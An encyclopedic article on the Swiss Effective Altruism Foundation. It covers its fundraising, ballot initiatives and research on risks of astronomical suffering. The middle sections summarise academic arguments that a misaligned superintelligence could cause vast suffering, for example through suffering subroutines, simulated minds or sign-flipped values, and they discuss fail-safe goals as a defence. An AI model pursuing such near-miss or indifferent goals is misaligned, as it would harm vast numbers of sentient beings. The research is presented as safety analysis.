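# The Effective Altruism Foundation: its projects, its research on risks of extreme suffering, and its closure

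## From a humanist association in Basel to a family of projects, 2012 to 2017

The Effective Altruism Foundation (EAF; in German, Stiftung für Effektiven Altruismus) was a Swiss charity with its legal seat in Basel. It raised money for other charities, launched popular votes on animal welfare and foreign aid, and organised the effective altruism movement in the German-speaking countries. It also housed the Foundational Research Institute (FRI), a small research project on the worst outcomes that advanced artificial intelligence might bring about. EAF no longer operates and has been in formal liquidation since 16 December 2024. In its closing notice, it describes itself as "a family of non-profit organizations", which fits because several of its projects became separate organisations.

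*Effective Altruism*, a page on Lucius Caviola's personal website, describes effective altruism as a philosophy and social movement that uses evidence and reason to find the most effective ways to benefit others. Suffering-focused ethics is a family of moral views that give more weight to reducing suffering than to creating happiness. An s-risk is a risk of suffering on an astronomical scale, far beyond all that has existed on Earth. Longtermism is the view that improving the far future is a leading moral priority.

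### Two associations and a foundation

The Effective Altruism Foundation grew out of GBS Switzerland, a humanist association in Basel. The association was a chapter of the Giordano Bruno Stiftung, a German humanist foundation, and the two ran effective altruism as a joint project. The Giordano Bruno Stiftung's *Effective Altruism* sets out the argument they put to their supporters, which comes from the philosopher Peter Singer. Someone walking past a pond sees a child drowning and can save it at the cost of a €500 suit. Nearly everyone would wade in. But anyone who judges that the child matters more than €500 of private luxury must, to be consistent, judge the same way when the €500 would go to a charity. The German foundation added the empirical premise that some aid organisations are several orders of magnitude more effective than others, so the choice of charity also matters greatly.

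A second association in Basel, Effective Altruism Switzerland (EACH), obtained tax-deductible status slightly earlier than GBS Switzerland. Some large early donations therefore went to EACH, which hired some of the staff, and both associations paid for the same projects. According to the Effective Altruism Foundation, GBS Switzerland transferred all its activities and funds to the new foundation in November 2015, and EACH dissolved on 15 December. The foundation's charter set the aim of improving life for "as many sentient beings as extensively as possible". It listed poverty, animal suffering, international cooperation and responsible approaches to future technologies, a range broad enough to cover almost everything the organisation later did.

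Adriano Mannino, a philosopher, co-founded the foundation and was president of its board. Caviola was also a co-founder and for a time its director. Jonas Vollmer was vice-president of the board from 2015, according to the Foundational Research Institute's *FRI Financial Statement 2016*. By June 2017, Mannino had resigned, Lukas Gloor was president, and the philosopher Thomas Metzinger was a board member. The foundation gave several reasons for Mannino's resignation, including his strategic differences with the management, his wish to do research and writing, and possible conflicts of interest with projects he wanted to start.

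In 2016 the foundation opened a new headquarters in Berlin and grew from 13 to more than 25 full-time equivalents. In *Our plans for 2017*, it reported this growth with some pride but admitted that it had spread its resources over too many projects. The executive management changed at the end of 2016. A year later, in its *Annual Review 2017*, the foundation was more critical of itself, saying that it had grown too fast and without adequate planning. Staff had fallen to 18.5 full-time equivalents, with half of the drop due to one project leaving. The foundation also stopped calling itself a think tank and began calling itself a "project incubator".

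### Poker winnings and tax deductions

Raising for Effective Giving (REG) began in July 2014 at the World Series of Poker in Las Vegas. Professional players Liv Boeree, Igor Kurganov and Philipp Gruissem founded it with the Swiss group; the EA Forum's *Raising for Effective Giving* also lists Stefan Huber as a founder. Members pledged a share of their income to charities that REG recommended. REG chose poker because professionals judge a bet by its average return over many hands, regardless of luck in any one hand, and it asked them to judge donations the same way. About fifty members had joined within months. Most of the money came from a few high-stakes players, and later also from the two largest online poker sites. In 2017 PokerStars gave about $230,000 to the Machine Intelligence Research Institute and the Future of Humanity Institute, both of which worked on risks from AI.

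The Effective Altruism Foundation reports that REG raised over $14 million on costs of just over $500,000. More than $6 million went to global poverty, more than $3 million to animal welfare and more than $3.5 million to risks from emerging technologies. The foundation estimates that nobody would otherwise have donated this money.

The Effective Altruism Foundation's *Review of fundraising activities of EAF in 2018* explains how it made such estimates. Most of that year's donations came through the Double Up Drive, a December campaign in which some donors matched the gifts of others. The campaign brought in $5.44 million, of which REG credited itself with $3.25 million. This included all $2.72 million of the matching funds, because the matchers had learned about effective altruism through REG. For the matched gifts, staff looked at the history of each donor of $10,000 or more and asked the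 donors and charities what would have happened without the campaign. Where they had no information, they attributed 10% of the gift to the campaign. They applied the resulting average, 15%, to the smaller donors too.

So most of the credit depends on assuming that the matchers would have given nothing comparable if REG had not existed. That is plausible for poker players in 2014 but less obviously so for 2018, when effective altruism was much better known. The foundation conceded that it had not corrected for donors who would have found the movement another way. The costs are low partly because they leave out what the staff could have earned elsewhere. The foundation put REG's share of those forgone earnings at $150,000 for 2018, on top of $68,505 in expenses. Even counting both, its estimate for the year works out to more than $20 raised per dollar spent or forgone.

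The Effective Altruism Foundation tried to extend REG beyond poker to daily fantasy sports, e-sports, corporate giving, consulting and finance, but none of these attempts succeeded. By the end of 2017, the foundation had concluded that extra activity within poker no longer brought in much extra money, and it cut back to the most important contacts. The $5.16 million credited to REG for 2018 came after that decision, mostly from existing relationships. The foundation's list of projects, revised after 2021, still includes REG as ongoing.

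The other fundraising project was a tax service. A German donor could not deduct a gift to an American charity from taxable income, but could deduct a gift to the foundation, which then passed the money on. Between 2014 and late 2021, when the service ended, over €19 million went this way to charities in the movement. Much of it would have reached them regardless, and here the foundation used a small model. It assumed a price elasticity of –1, meaning roughly that a 1% rise in the cost of giving lowers donations by 1%. If A is the amount donors gave and m their marginal tax rate, then without the deduction they would have given

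C = A × √(1 – m).

At the 33% rate assumed for Germany, C is about 82% of A, so 18% of the donation can be attributed to the service. At the Swiss rate of 17%, the share is only 9%. Across all countries, the model attributed $385,609 of the $2.49 million regranted in 2018 to the service. Subtracting $102,758 in expenses and $225,000 for the staff's forgone earnings leaves a net gain of $57,851.

That last figure looks worse than it is because it values a year of staff time at $250,000. Without that item, the gain is about $283,000. The model also leaves out donors who, without a deduction, would have switched to a less effective charity at home, so the foundation thought the model probably understated the benefit.

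### Animals at the ballot box

GBS Switzerland launched Sentience Politics in 2013 to campaign for non-human animals. It mainly used popular initiatives, which let Swiss campaigners force a binding vote on their own proposal if they collect enough signatures. The authorities may respond with a milder counterproposal. The first initiatives, called "sustainable nutrition", aimed to get more vegetarian and vegan meals into public canteens. Sentience Politics reasoned that changing food policy spares many animals for little effort, and that even a losing campaign gets newspaper coverage.

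| Place | Subject | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Zurich | Sustainable nutrition | Counterproposal passed, November 2017, 60% in favour |
| Basel | Sustainable nutrition | Defeat, March 2018, 67% against |
| Lucerne | Sustainable nutrition | Counterproposal passed, September 2018, 60% in favour |
| Berlin Friedrichshain-Kreuzberg | Sustainable nutrition | Weaker version without a vote, about 2018 |
| Canton of Basel-City | Basic rights for primates | Defeat, 74.7% against |
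| Switzerland | Ban on factory farming | Defeat, September 2022, 62.9% against |

Both victories were for counterproposals that mentioned only sustainable or environmentally friendly food, whereas the original texts had mentioned plant-based and animal-friendly food. The foundation never evaluated what changed in the canteens.

Sentience Politics began to expand abroad in the second half of 2016. The foundation reversed the expansion early in 2017 and split the project in two that June. The Swiss campaigners kept the name and became independent. The international research branch became the Sentience Institute, under Kelly Witwicki and Jacy Reese, with a starting grant of $60,000. The foundation was pleased with the outcome but described the negotiations as needlessly long and strenuous for everyone.

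The national initiative against factory farming was Sentience Politics' long-term goal, and much of the groundwork was laid while it was part of the foundation. The initiative would have written the dignity of farm animals into the constitution and required all farms to meet at least the 2018 standards of Bio Suisse, the Swiss organic label, within 25 years. The same rules would have applied to imports. *Factory Farming Initiative*, the Swiss government's official summary, lists the objections that Swiss animal protection law was already among the strictest in the world, that the import rules would breach trade agreements and that food would become more expensive.

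The foundation had earlier put the chance of success at perhaps 1–10%, so the defeat was no surprise. In the campaign's post-mortem, Philipp Ryf of Sentience Politics doubted that putting so many demands into one text had been wise. He also thought the group should have sought allies before launching, above all farmers, whom voters trusted as experts. Support ranged from 43% among voters under 30 to 27% among those aged 70 and over, and was higher among women (44%) than men (30%).

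Sentience Politics had also begun research on wild animals. The premise was that an animal's suffering counts regardless of its species, so suffering in nature counts too, and that there is a great deal of it because wild animals are so numerous. When Sentience Politics left, the foundation kept this work as a separate project, Wild-Animal Suffering Research, which used ecology, biology and economics to look for policies that might help. Earmarked donations funded it entirely, and its planned budget for 2018 was CHF 137,257. In January 2019 it merged with Utility Farm to form the Wild Animal Initiative, an independent organisation.

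### The Zurich aid initiative

In spring 2016 the foundation also launched an initiative on global poverty. It would have required the city of Zurich to spend 1% of its budget on aid organisations that independent research, particularly randomised controlled trials, had shown to be effective. Zurich was then spending about $3 million a year on development aid; 1% of the budget would have been about $87 million. Campaigners collected the required 3,000 signatures and submitted them that November. In March 2018 the city government submitted a motion to reject the initiative, which was still on the city parliament's agenda a year later (Gemeinderat Zürich (2019)). Influential charities disliked both the sum and the emphasis on trials. The organisers had put their chance of winning at about 9% at the launch, but later thought it was below 1%.

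They won through the counterproposal, whose first draft did not mention effectiveness. In June 2018 the foundation presented its case to the council's finance commission and promised to withdraw the original text in return for changes. The revised version set aid at between 0.3 and 1 "tax percentage point", a much smaller unit than a percentage of the budget, with an exemption for years of heavy deficit. It also tied grants to the available scientific research on effectiveness and cost-effectiveness. On 17 November 2019, 70% of voters accepted the counterproposal, and the yearly aid budget was to rise to around $8 million.

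The foundation valued the result at $20–160 million in present value, against a cost of roughly $25,000 in cash and $190,000 in staff time. It started from an extra $5 million a year, reduced this to $4 million to allow for deficits, and assumed that the policy would last about fifty years. It then discounted future payments at between 2% and 12% a year. Fifty years of payments at $4 million a year are worth about $126 million today at a 2% discount rate and about $33 million at 12%.

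The baseline should have been questioned more closely. Beat Metzler (2019) reported in *Ein Prozent*, a newspaper article from the week before the vote, that Zurich already planned to spend about CHF 5 million in 2019, up from the usual 3 million. If the city would have stayed at that level anyway, the vote added 3 million a year instead of 5, and the estimate shrinks by two-fifths, though the initiative may have prompted the earlier rise. The amount of added funding also doesn't show how much good it did. The foundation expected much of the money to go to large local charities. It estimated that each dollar spent did as much good as $1.40 to $50 donated to the top recommendations of the charity evaluator GiveWell, a range whose low end is no better than ordinary fundraising.

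Two right-wing parties opposed the counterproposal. The Swiss People's Party (SVP) argued that aid was a federal task and mostly useless, and the Liberals (FDP) feared more bureaucracy and thought it unclear where the money would go. Metzler also reported that effective altruists were accused more generally of "Eindimensionalität", or one-dimensionality, because they want every franc to relieve as much suffering as possible. In the same article, Noémie Zurlinden, an economist and co-initiator, defended the focus on measurable results. She said that researchers now understand many areas of aid well and have shown, for instance, that handing out mosquito nets reduces deaths from malaria. Dina Pomeranz, a development economist at the University of Zurich who was then on the foundation's academic advisory board, agreed that better data had made the effects of aid far easier to measure.

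### Building a movement in German

Zurich was the most visible result of a broader effort to make effective altruism known in Switzerland, Germany and Austria. In 2014 the staff were still running talks and meetups at the universities of Basel, Bern and St. Gallen. From 2015 they organised the largest effective altruism conferences in continental Europe at the time, first in Basel and then twice in Berlin. Attendance in Berlin rose from over 250 in 2016 to 350 in 2017. By the end of 2017 they were supporting 32 local groups with speakers, guides and meetings for group leaders. The Effective Altruism Foundation also reports over 150 media appearances between 2014 and 2019. It later handed this work to other organisations.

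These figures measure activity, and it is hard to say how many people changed what they did. The closest estimate comes from career coaching. The foundation held over 80 coaching sessions in 2018 and 2019 and credited them with about 66 "expected impact-adjusted significant plan changes", a unit that weights each career change by its estimated value.

Publicity brought criticism of the whole movement. In *Gegensätze* (2019), an issue of a Swiss wealth-management magazine, Georg von Schnurbein, who directed the University of Basel's Center for Philanthropy Studies, called effective altruism elitist and dangerous. In his view, it denies that donors themselves know what is good, and its randomised trials suggest a precision they do not always have. The philosopher Stefan Riedener, interviewed alongside him, answered that effectiveness was never meant to be the only criterion. He said that rights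 and personal relationships also count, but that people give effectiveness too little weight. Von Schnurbein did not mention the foundation, but his complaint about trials applies to its first Zurich text, whose emphasis on them the organisers came to regard as a mistake.

### Where the money went

Research took a growing share of the funds, though the public projects drew the attention. In 2014 the two predecessor associations put CHF 29,204 into research, 3.7% of the total. In 2015 FRI received CHF 72,261, or 6.5%. In 2016 it received CHF 438,622, about half of the CHF 877,918 in unrestricted donations.

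The jump was smaller than those percentages suggest. The totals for 2014 and 2015 include grants passed on to other charities, which made up more than 60% of the money, while the 2016 figure covers only donations for the foundation's own projects. Without the grants, research's share was about 10% in 2014 and 18% in 2015. Adding restricted donations to the 2016 figure brings FRI's share down to 39%.

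FRI was a higher priority for the board than for donors who earmarked their gifts. In 2016, those donors gave CHF 134,621 to REG, CHF 134,687 to Sentience Politics and only CHF 52,394 to FRI. According to the Effective Altruism Foundation's accounts, the board allocated unrestricted money by weighing donors' preferences against its own view of where money would do the most good. It gave FRI CHF 438,622, almost as much as the CHF 439,295 it gave REG, Sentience Politics and public outreach combined.

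## The case for preventing extreme suffering from AI, 2013 to 2018

FRI began in July 2013 as a volunteer project and had no expenses that year, according to *Transparency*, the accounts page of the Center on Long-Term Risk, which FRI later became. Many of FRI's ideas came from Brian Tomasik, an American essayist who had written about the suffering of wild animals and about whether computer programs could suffer. In a 2013 essay he discussed how a spacefaring civilisation might multiply both kinds of suffering, and his colleagues at FRI credited that essay with essentially coining the term s-risk.

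Over the next five years, FRI's researchers developed these ideas into an argument that preventing suffering deserves priority, that the future could contain far more suffering than the past, that advanced AI could be a major cause of it, and that some kinds of work on AI would make the worst outcomes less likely. The first claim, which is ethical, is the most controversial, but much of the rest doesn't depend on it. Someone who gives happiness and suffering equal weight still has a reason to prevent suffering on an astronomical scale, though perhaps not to put it first.

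### Why suffering might come first

In the Center on Long-Term Risk's *The Case for Suffering-Focused Ethics* (2016), Lukas Gloor and Adriano Mannino offered four intuitions and said that any one of them could justify making suffering a moral priority.

In one thought experiment, a visitor can either make the 1,000 miserable inhabitants of one planet happy or create a million happy beings on an empty planet. Many people would go to the miserable planet first, which suggests that helping those who exist matters more than adding happy lives. But this intuition is hard to turn into a theory. If adding a happy life is morally neutral, then creating a very happy child seems no better than creating a fairly happy one, and Gloor and Mannino admitted that this is strange.

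Another of their thought experiments offers a choice between a painless death now and a week of the worst possible torture followed by forty years of bliss. Some people would accept the torture. Gloor and Mannino replied that accepting this trade for oneself doesn't justify imposing it on others. A person may gladly cross hot sand for a swim. But suppose a programmer used 10% of a computer to create momentary experiences of burning feet and 90% to create momentary experiences of swimming, with no memory connecting them. The minds with burning feet would never experience the swim, so nothing would compensate them for the pain.

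The authors also argued that happiness has diminishing returns. Many people would prefer a world of ten billion perfectly happy people to one with a billion times as many people, whose lives contain some severe suffering but are still worth living. But few would say that an additional victim of extreme suffering matters less because there are already so many others.

The remaining intuition is that happiness consists in the absence of suffering. In *Tranquilism*, Gloor (2017) developed it into a theory of well-being with roots in Buddhism and Epicurus. According to tranquilism, an experience is bad only to the extent that it contains a craving, a conscious need to change something about the experience. A moment without craving is as good as a moment can be, so deep contentment is as good as ecstasy. Gloor accepted that dreamless sleep is as good as both. He pointed to pain asymbolia, a condition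 in which people feel pain but don't mind it. If there is no reason to relieve such pain, ordinary pain may be bad because of the craving for it to stop.

The most serious objection is that if suffering is bad because the sufferer wants it to end, happiness might be good because the happy person wants it to continue. Gloor replied that we would still have to decide whether a satisfied craving is better than no craving. He added that some happy states involve no wish to prolong them, giving the example of people who feel content after taking a sleeping pill but rarely fight sleep to keep the feeling.

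That reply is only partly convincing. The sleeping pill example shows that some happiness comes without the wish, but the objection requires only that some happiness comes with it. Gloor was more convincing when he limited the theory's scope. He argued that much of the value of holding one's newborn child comes from the parent's goals and life story, and that tranquilism covers only the experience itself. This limit also allows him to count people's desire to go on living as a separate moral reason. It means that tranquilism matters most for decisions about creating new beings, who have no goals yet.

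### Risks that survival makes possible

In September 2016 David Althaus and Gloor applied these values to the far future in the Center on Long-Term Risk's *Reducing Risks of Astronomical Suffering*. The philosopher Nick Bostrom had defined "existential risk" as anything that would destroy intelligent life from Earth or drastically curtail its potential, which covers both extinction and futures full of misery. Althaus and Gloor objected that many writers used the term to mean extinction alone.

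A future can include an s-risk even if humanity wastes almost none of its potential. Althaus and Gloor imagined a future with 10³⁵ happy beings and 10²⁵ unhappy ones, or one unhappy being for every ten billion happy ones. The unhappy beings would still vastly outnumber all the humans who have ever lived, and creating them would count as an s-risk.

Althaus and Gloor compared preventing extinction to buying lottery tickets for possible futures, a few of them utopian and some terrible. Whether a person should consider survival good depends on how much happiness they think can make up for a unit of suffering. The expected ratio of happiness to suffering in the future has to be higher than that. Some prominent effective altruists had privately put the expected ratio at a million to one. Althaus and Gloor agreed that it was probably above one, but thought a million was far too confident, because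 nobody knows what the future holds and technology had already made life worse for farmed animals.

They also argued that many unlikely routes to disaster can add up to a substantial risk. For instance, ten independent routes with a 1% chance each give a total of almost 10%. But the routes they described are not independent, because several of them are possible only if software can suffer.

In *S-risks*, a talk at an effective altruism conference in Boston, Max Daniel (2017) presented s-risks as the worst kind of existential risk because they combine the largest scope with the greatest severity. He warned against concluding from this alone that preventing them is the best thing to do, because it also matters how probable a risk is, how hard it is to reduce, and how many people are already working on it.

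Daniel thought s-risks could arise even if no one wanted suffering. People might create sentient programs that cannot communicate, and never notice their distress. An AI with a goal unrelated to suffering, such as making paperclips, might run simulations of sentient beings for research. Agents competing for resources might threaten one another with suffering that none of them wants.

From this he concluded that s-risks were not much less likely than extinction caused by AI, because the same technologies would produce both. That doesn't quite follow, since an s-risk also requires the AI to create enormous numbers of minds that suffer. The Center on Long-Term Risk's *Beginner’s guide to reducing s-risks* later took the more cautious position that the worst s-risks seem much less likely than human extinction.

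### AI as cause and cure

*Superintelligence as a Cause or Cure for Risks of Astronomical Suffering* (Sotala and Gloor, 2017), published in *Informatica*, was the fullest treatment of the idea in an academic journal. Kaj Sotala was an associate researcher at FRI who had previously worked for the Machine Intelligence Research Institute. He later discussed the paper in the Future of Life Institute podcast *Astronomical Future Suffering and Superintelligence with Kaj Sotala*.

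The paper distinguishes three outcomes. In an "astronomical" outcome, the suffering of a fraction of a huge population exceeds all the suffering in Earth's history. In a "net" outcome, more people at some point lead mostly unhappy lives than mostly happy ones. In a "pan-generational net" outcome, mostly unhappy lives outnumber mostly happy ones among all the people who will ever live. Classical utilitarians, who weigh happiness and suffering equally, might accept an astronomical or even a net outcome if it made greater happiness possible elsewhere, but they would always reject a pan-generational net outcome.

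A superintelligence, meaning an AI far more capable than humans, could prevent such outcomes if it had good values and enough power to overrule everyone else. Without one, competition might favor the most productive minds, and unhappy minds could be more productive than happy ones. Better technology would also let sadists harm more victims and keep them alive for longer.

Sotala and Gloor also described ways in which a superintelligence could cause the suffering itself:

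- It might build worker programs that feel something like pain, because pain is an efficient way to steer behaviour. The authors called these "suffering subroutines", a term from Tomasik.
- It might simulate conscious beings to study psychology or the history of evolution, and so repeat the suffering of wild animals. Bostrom had called this "mind crime".
- It might have almost the right values, with a flaw that ruins the result. Human values have themselves included such flaws. In Victorian London, some opposed anaesthesia in childbirth because it might cause "lascivious" dreams.

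How likely this is depends heavily on what it takes to suffer. An indifferent AI would probably create many suffering algorithms by accident if simple algorithms can suffer, but fewer if suffering requires a particular kind of self-model. Sotala and Gloor left open the question of what suffering requires and called for research on it.

They also considered reasons for optimism. People generally cause suffering because it is convenient, so cheaper alternatives such as cultured meat could end some of it. And if future civilisations use resources to produce either pure pleasure or pure pain as efficiently as possible, even a slight preference for kindness would lead them to produce more pleasure than pain. This makes a mostly unhappy universe less likely, but it does little to rule out an astronomical amount of suffering within a mostly happy one.

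### Making failure less terrible

Most work on AI alignment, the effort to give AI systems the goals that people intend, aimed at complete success. In 2016 Gloor proposed "fail-safe" measures, which would make the result less terrible if alignment failed. The reason, according to the Center on Long-Term Risk's publication list *Future Suffering & Macrostrategy*, was that the usual approach aimed at one highly specific best case and few people were working on avoiding the worst cases. The online reference page *Risks of Astronomical Suffering* says that the Machine Intelligence Research Institute and the Future of Humanity Institute had also looked at preventing s-risks, but much less.

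One such measure is a fallback goal. An AI would have an ambitious main goal and a simpler, more modest one that takes over if the main goal fails certain safety tests. The designers would have to choose tests that people with different values could accept, and make sure the switch happens at the right moment. The fallback also shouldn't be something like "reduce suffering", because a rival AI could then threaten to create suffering to get its way. Researchers later tried to solve this problem with surrogate goals.

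Fail-safe measures matter because an AI with almost the right goals can be worse than one with entirely wrong goals. An AI that only maximises paperclips has no particular reason to create misery, but if an AI contains a full description V of what humans value, a small error could make it maximise –V, the opposite. Eliezer Yudkowsky, a researcher at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, proposed never giving an AI a complete description of human values, so that reversing its goal would not direct it towards the worst outcomes.

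Gloor also worried about less exotic near misses. An AI meant to create as many happy minds as possible might create vast numbers of minds without understanding what makes them happy. He therefore judged that alignment work was roughly neutral or slightly positive for reducing suffering if researchers ignored the worst cases, and strongly positive if they took care to avoid them. He favoured AI systems that let people correct them, and limited systems that would buy time before anyone tried to specify human values in full. The Center on Long-Term Risk later concluded that solving alignment seemed neither necessary nor sufficient to prevent s-risks.

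### What follows for human survival

In 2018 Gloor considered what these arguments meant for priorities. He called a set of values "downside-focused" if, given the facts, people who hold it should mainly try to make bad things less likely. Even someone who weighs happiness and suffering equally would focus on suffering if the future looked bleak enough, but Gloor thought it looked fairly good by such a person's standards. He estimated very roughly that people would be downside-focused in practice if they cared more than 100 times as much about preventing extreme suffering as about creating extreme happiness.

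An example with invented numbers shows how the two sides can differ. Suppose extinction has a value of 0 and, if humanity survives, 1% of futures are s-risks worth –1000 and the other 99% are worth +100. The expected value of survival is then 99 – 10 = 89 for someone who counts both good and bad futures, and –10 for someone who counts only the suffering.

| Change | Counts happiness and suffering | Counts only suffering |
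|---|---|---|
| One more percentage point of survival | +0.89 | –0.10 |
| Halving the s-risk, from 1% to 0.5% of surviving futures | +4.4 | +4.0 |

The two agree about s-risks but not about survival. Someone in between, who multiplies the suffering by a weight w, values survival at 99 – 10w, which is negative once w exceeds 9.9. This threshold follows the lottery-ticket rule, because expected happiness in the example is 9.9 times expected suffering.

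The agreement is weaker than it appears in the table. If only 0.01% of surviving futures were s-risks, halving that share would be worth 0.044 to the person who counts both sides, while raising the chance of survival by one percentage point would be worth almost 1. That person would still welcome work on s-risks but would rarely choose to fund it.

The kind of extinction risk also matters. Gloor thought there was a roughly 80–90% chance that a large nuclear or biological catastrophe would delay space colonisation rather than prevent it. The survivors might rebuild with worse values or more dangerous rivalries, so preventing the catastrophe could reduce s-risks. But it would also make colonisation somewhat more likely, and he tentatively thought this effect was larger. He therefore considered preventing such catastrophes unpromising and possibly harmful from a downside-focused point of view.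 A hostile or indifferent AI, by contrast, could colonise space after destroying humanity, so both sides had reason to work on AI.

This raises the objection that downside-focused people should want humanity to die out, which the philosopher Simon Knutsson later examined at length. Gloor answered that they should not increase extinction risks. In his view, morality includes respect for other people's goals as well as compassion, and people who sabotage each other's projects over differences in values all end up worse off.

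The argument assumes that actions today matter mostly through their effects on the far future. Another paper by Tomasik, also published by FRI, gives a reason to doubt this. If advanced civilisations run many short simulations of their ancestors, most people with our experiences may be living in a simulation. Helping someone today would then help in every copy, but efforts to shape the far future would succeed only in the rare copy that has a far future.

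### Cooperating with distant strangers

Gloor's answer about extinction relied on moral trade, in which people with different values each do something that matters greatly to the other and costs them little. People worried about suffering can support humanity's survival, for example, while AI researchers who hope for a utopia put some effort into avoiding the worst failures. Caspar Oesterheld, a researcher at FRI, extended this in 2017 to beings whom nobody on Earth will ever meet. His "multiverse-wide cooperation" rests on four premises:

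1. The universe, or a multiverse, is large enough to contain many civilisations beyond our reach.
2. Some of their members reason much as we do, so our choosing to cooperate is evidence that they cooperate too.
3. Such evidence is a reason to act, even though our choice has no causal effect on theirs.
4. They have different values from ours and care about what happens here, and we can make reasonable guesses about what they want.

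Suppose each of two civilisations can give up one unit of what it values to create three units of what the other values. If both do so, each has a net gain of two units. A civilisation that cooperates loses one unit for certain, so it benefits only if cooperating raises the probability that the other side cooperates by more than a third.

Causal decision theorists reject the third premise. They hold that a choice should depend only on what it causes, so in the example cooperating loses one unit. Someone who accepts the premise can still doubt that the correlation is strong enough. Few people have considered the argument, and distant beings who have considered it may think about it differently. Our guesses about their values could also be badly wrong. Such a mistake would do little harm where the practical advice is to be considerate towards other value systems, because ordinary cooperation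 on Earth is already a reason to do that.

### The policy paper of 2015

The foundation's public message on AI had been far more conventional. On 12 November 2015 it published Mannino, Althaus and colleagues (2015), in *Künstliche Intelligenz*, a German discussion paper whose other authors were Jonathan Erhardt, Gloor, Thomas Metzinger and the physicist Adrian Hutter. The Effective Altruism Foundation's *Artificial Intelligence* (2015), an English summary, followed in December. It recommended six measures:

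1. Promote a factual public debate about AI.
2. Update the law and make manufacturers invest more in safety and reliability.
3. Find out whether social systems can cope with automation, and consider a basic income or a negative income tax.
4. Fund research on the risks of AI.
5. Encourage international collaboration, on the model of the physics laboratory CERN, to avoid an arms race.
6. Put research on AI systems that might suffer under the supervision of ethics committees, like those for animal experiments.

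Only the sixth measure came close to FRI's particular concern. The German text applied it to self-optimising, brain-like systems that would very probably be able to suffer, while the English text stated more broadly that certain AI systems, particularly brain-like ones, "are likely to have the capacity to suffer". Both summaries presented the long-term danger as an existential risk and neither called for putting suffering ahead of happiness, so a person with almost any moral outlook could have supported the list.

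Several of the forecasts have held up well. Mannino and colleagues wrote in 2015 that self-driving cars were already demonstrably safer than human drivers. That was a strong claim at the time, but the evidence for it is much better now. Waymo, which runs driverless taxis in American cities, reports far fewer injury crashes than human drivers have. Mannino and colleagues also expected algorithms to increasingly improve themselves. This has happened in a looser sense, since AI systems now do a growing share of the work of developing their successors.

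Their main medical example, IBM's Watson, fared worse. They praised it as a diagnostician that surpassed doctors in some respects, but IBM sold much of its Watson health business in 2022. Their warning that automation could massively raise unemployment within 10 to 20 years can't be judged yet, because that period runs until 2035. The foundation later marked the English summary as outdated and not necessarily representative of its current views.

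## A change of strategy, a $1 million grant and a dispute over guidelines, 2018 to 2020

At the start of 2018, FRI's share of the budget was still only a third. The foundation planned to spend CHF 318,188 on FRI that year, CHF 268,571 on community work, CHF 229,664 on fundraising and the rest on wild animal research. Two years later, its single mission was to reduce s-risks, and it had handed over or stopped expanding nearly everything else.

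### Why the foundation narrowed its work

One reason was that its fundraising no longer matched its priorities. In 2018 the foundation came to believe that it could best reduce s-risks by supporting individual scholars, research groups and little-known organisations. In its plans for 2019, it called its earlier fundraising "ill-suited" to such recipients and admitted it had changed course too slowly. It had also hoped to advise wealthy philanthropists, but most of its conversations with them produced no results and it dropped the idea the following year.

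The other reason was that work on s-risks draws on computer science, economics, political science and philosophy, and few researchers can move between them. The foundation expected to find such researchers mainly among longtermists. But until 2018, longtermists worried about extinction had worked very little with those worried about s-risks, and the foundation thought its research got less attention as a result. After asking other groups for feedback, it decided to do less public moral advocacy and more research.

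In 2018 the foundation named Stefan Torges co-executive director alongside Jonas Vollmer. It began handing its community work to local groups and two international organisations, the Centre for Effective Altruism (CEA) and the Local Effective Altruism Network. REG and the tax service carried on at their existing size. In August 2019 the foundation realised that it had not done enough to secure the national coordination of the German community, and it had to put more resources into that work.

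The foundation also stopped letting donors earmark gifts for particular projects, except perhaps for large donations. Donors had earmarked little for FRI in 2016, so the new rule made it easier to move money into research.

| Year | Planned budget | Expected full-time equivalents | Reserves when planning |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2018 | CHF 953,679 | 14–19 | 11 months |
| 2019 | $925,000 | 12 | 18 months |
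| 2020 | $994,000 | 7.4 | 15 months |

The budget per position rose from about $77,000 in 2019 to about $134,000 in 2020. The foundation attributed the increase to the cost of living in London and the loss of free office space. Its finances were sound, but at the end of 2018 "a very small number of donors" supplied 80% of its funding.

### London, the workshops and an unspent fund

The foundation had first imagined FRI as a network that would keep its researchers in touch, since it expected some of them to leave for universities. In 2019 it studied what had made other research groups successful and concluded that it lacked research leadership and that its own researchers should work more closely together. It moved its headquarters from Berlin to Primrose Hill in London, where six people were to work. It expected to attract and keep staff more easily there, and to work with researchers in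 London and Oxford. Some supporters objected to the move and had the impression that the foundation had not thought it through. The foundation attributed this to its own careless communication.

It held three workshops on s-risks from AI that year. Junior researchers met in Berlin for two days in March, and a mixed group met near London for three days in November. The most ambitious workshop, in the San Francisco Bay Area in May, brought together 21 researchers on AI safety and strategy from institutions including DeepMind, OpenAI, the Machine Intelligence Research Institute and the Future of Humanity Institute. Participants rated the content 4.3 out of 5 and judged the event about four times as valuable as what they would otherwise have been doing. These ratings may be generous, since people who accept such an invitation are likely to be well disposed towards it, but the researchers' attendance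 was itself a change from the isolation of earlier years.

The foundation found it harder to give money away through the EAF Fund, which it had launched in 2018 to pay for outside work on s-risks. The Effective Altruism Foundation's *First application round of the EAF Fund* (2019) invited applications by 12 August for about $800,000 in available funding. The round led to six grants totalling $221,306, and the fund still held $600,000 in December. The foundation had planned to hire an analyst to look for projects but failed to fill the post. It advised donors to support the foundation itself, because the fund could not absorb much more money.

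Each year the Effective Altruism Foundation published a list of its own mistakes, and planning appears in three lists in a row. The foundation reported that its first attempt at strategic planning, in 2017, had largely failed because it was too comprehensive and rigid, that it had invested too little in planning in 2018, and that it still had no reliable annual planning routine in 2019. It also admitted not foreseeing how much the new strategy would change its employees' daily work. Its most serious admission, given that it had just committed itself to research, was that it had missed its goals for written output in 2019. It had circulated nine internal articles and working papers at the workshops but published less than it intended.

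### Three beliefs that are dangerous together

The foundation also wrote rules about how to discuss the far future, because it wanted to work with other longtermists. *EAF's Guidelines for Discussing Astronomical Stakes (shared)*, by Vollmer, Torges, Lukas Gloor and David Althaus (2019), addressed everyone who wrote about the future from a suffering-focused point of view. They first wrote the text in March 2019; the version that Knutsson later obtained and quoted dates from 10 September.

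The authors feared that a reader might try to bring about human extinction in order to prevent suffering. They thought this most likely in someone who held three beliefs at once:

- **Negative future:** on its current course, civilisation will probably produce more bad than good.
- **Naive consequentialist unilateralism:** one should always maximise expected value as one sees it, even against common sense and the wishes of most other people.
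- **Taking ideas seriously:** one should act on one's explicit beliefs literally and look for unconventional ways to do so.

The authors did not want to discourage taking ideas seriously, which is central to effective altruism. They already argued against naive unilateralism but could not be sure of persuading everyone. The remaining factor was belief in a negative future, so they asked writers to promote it less.

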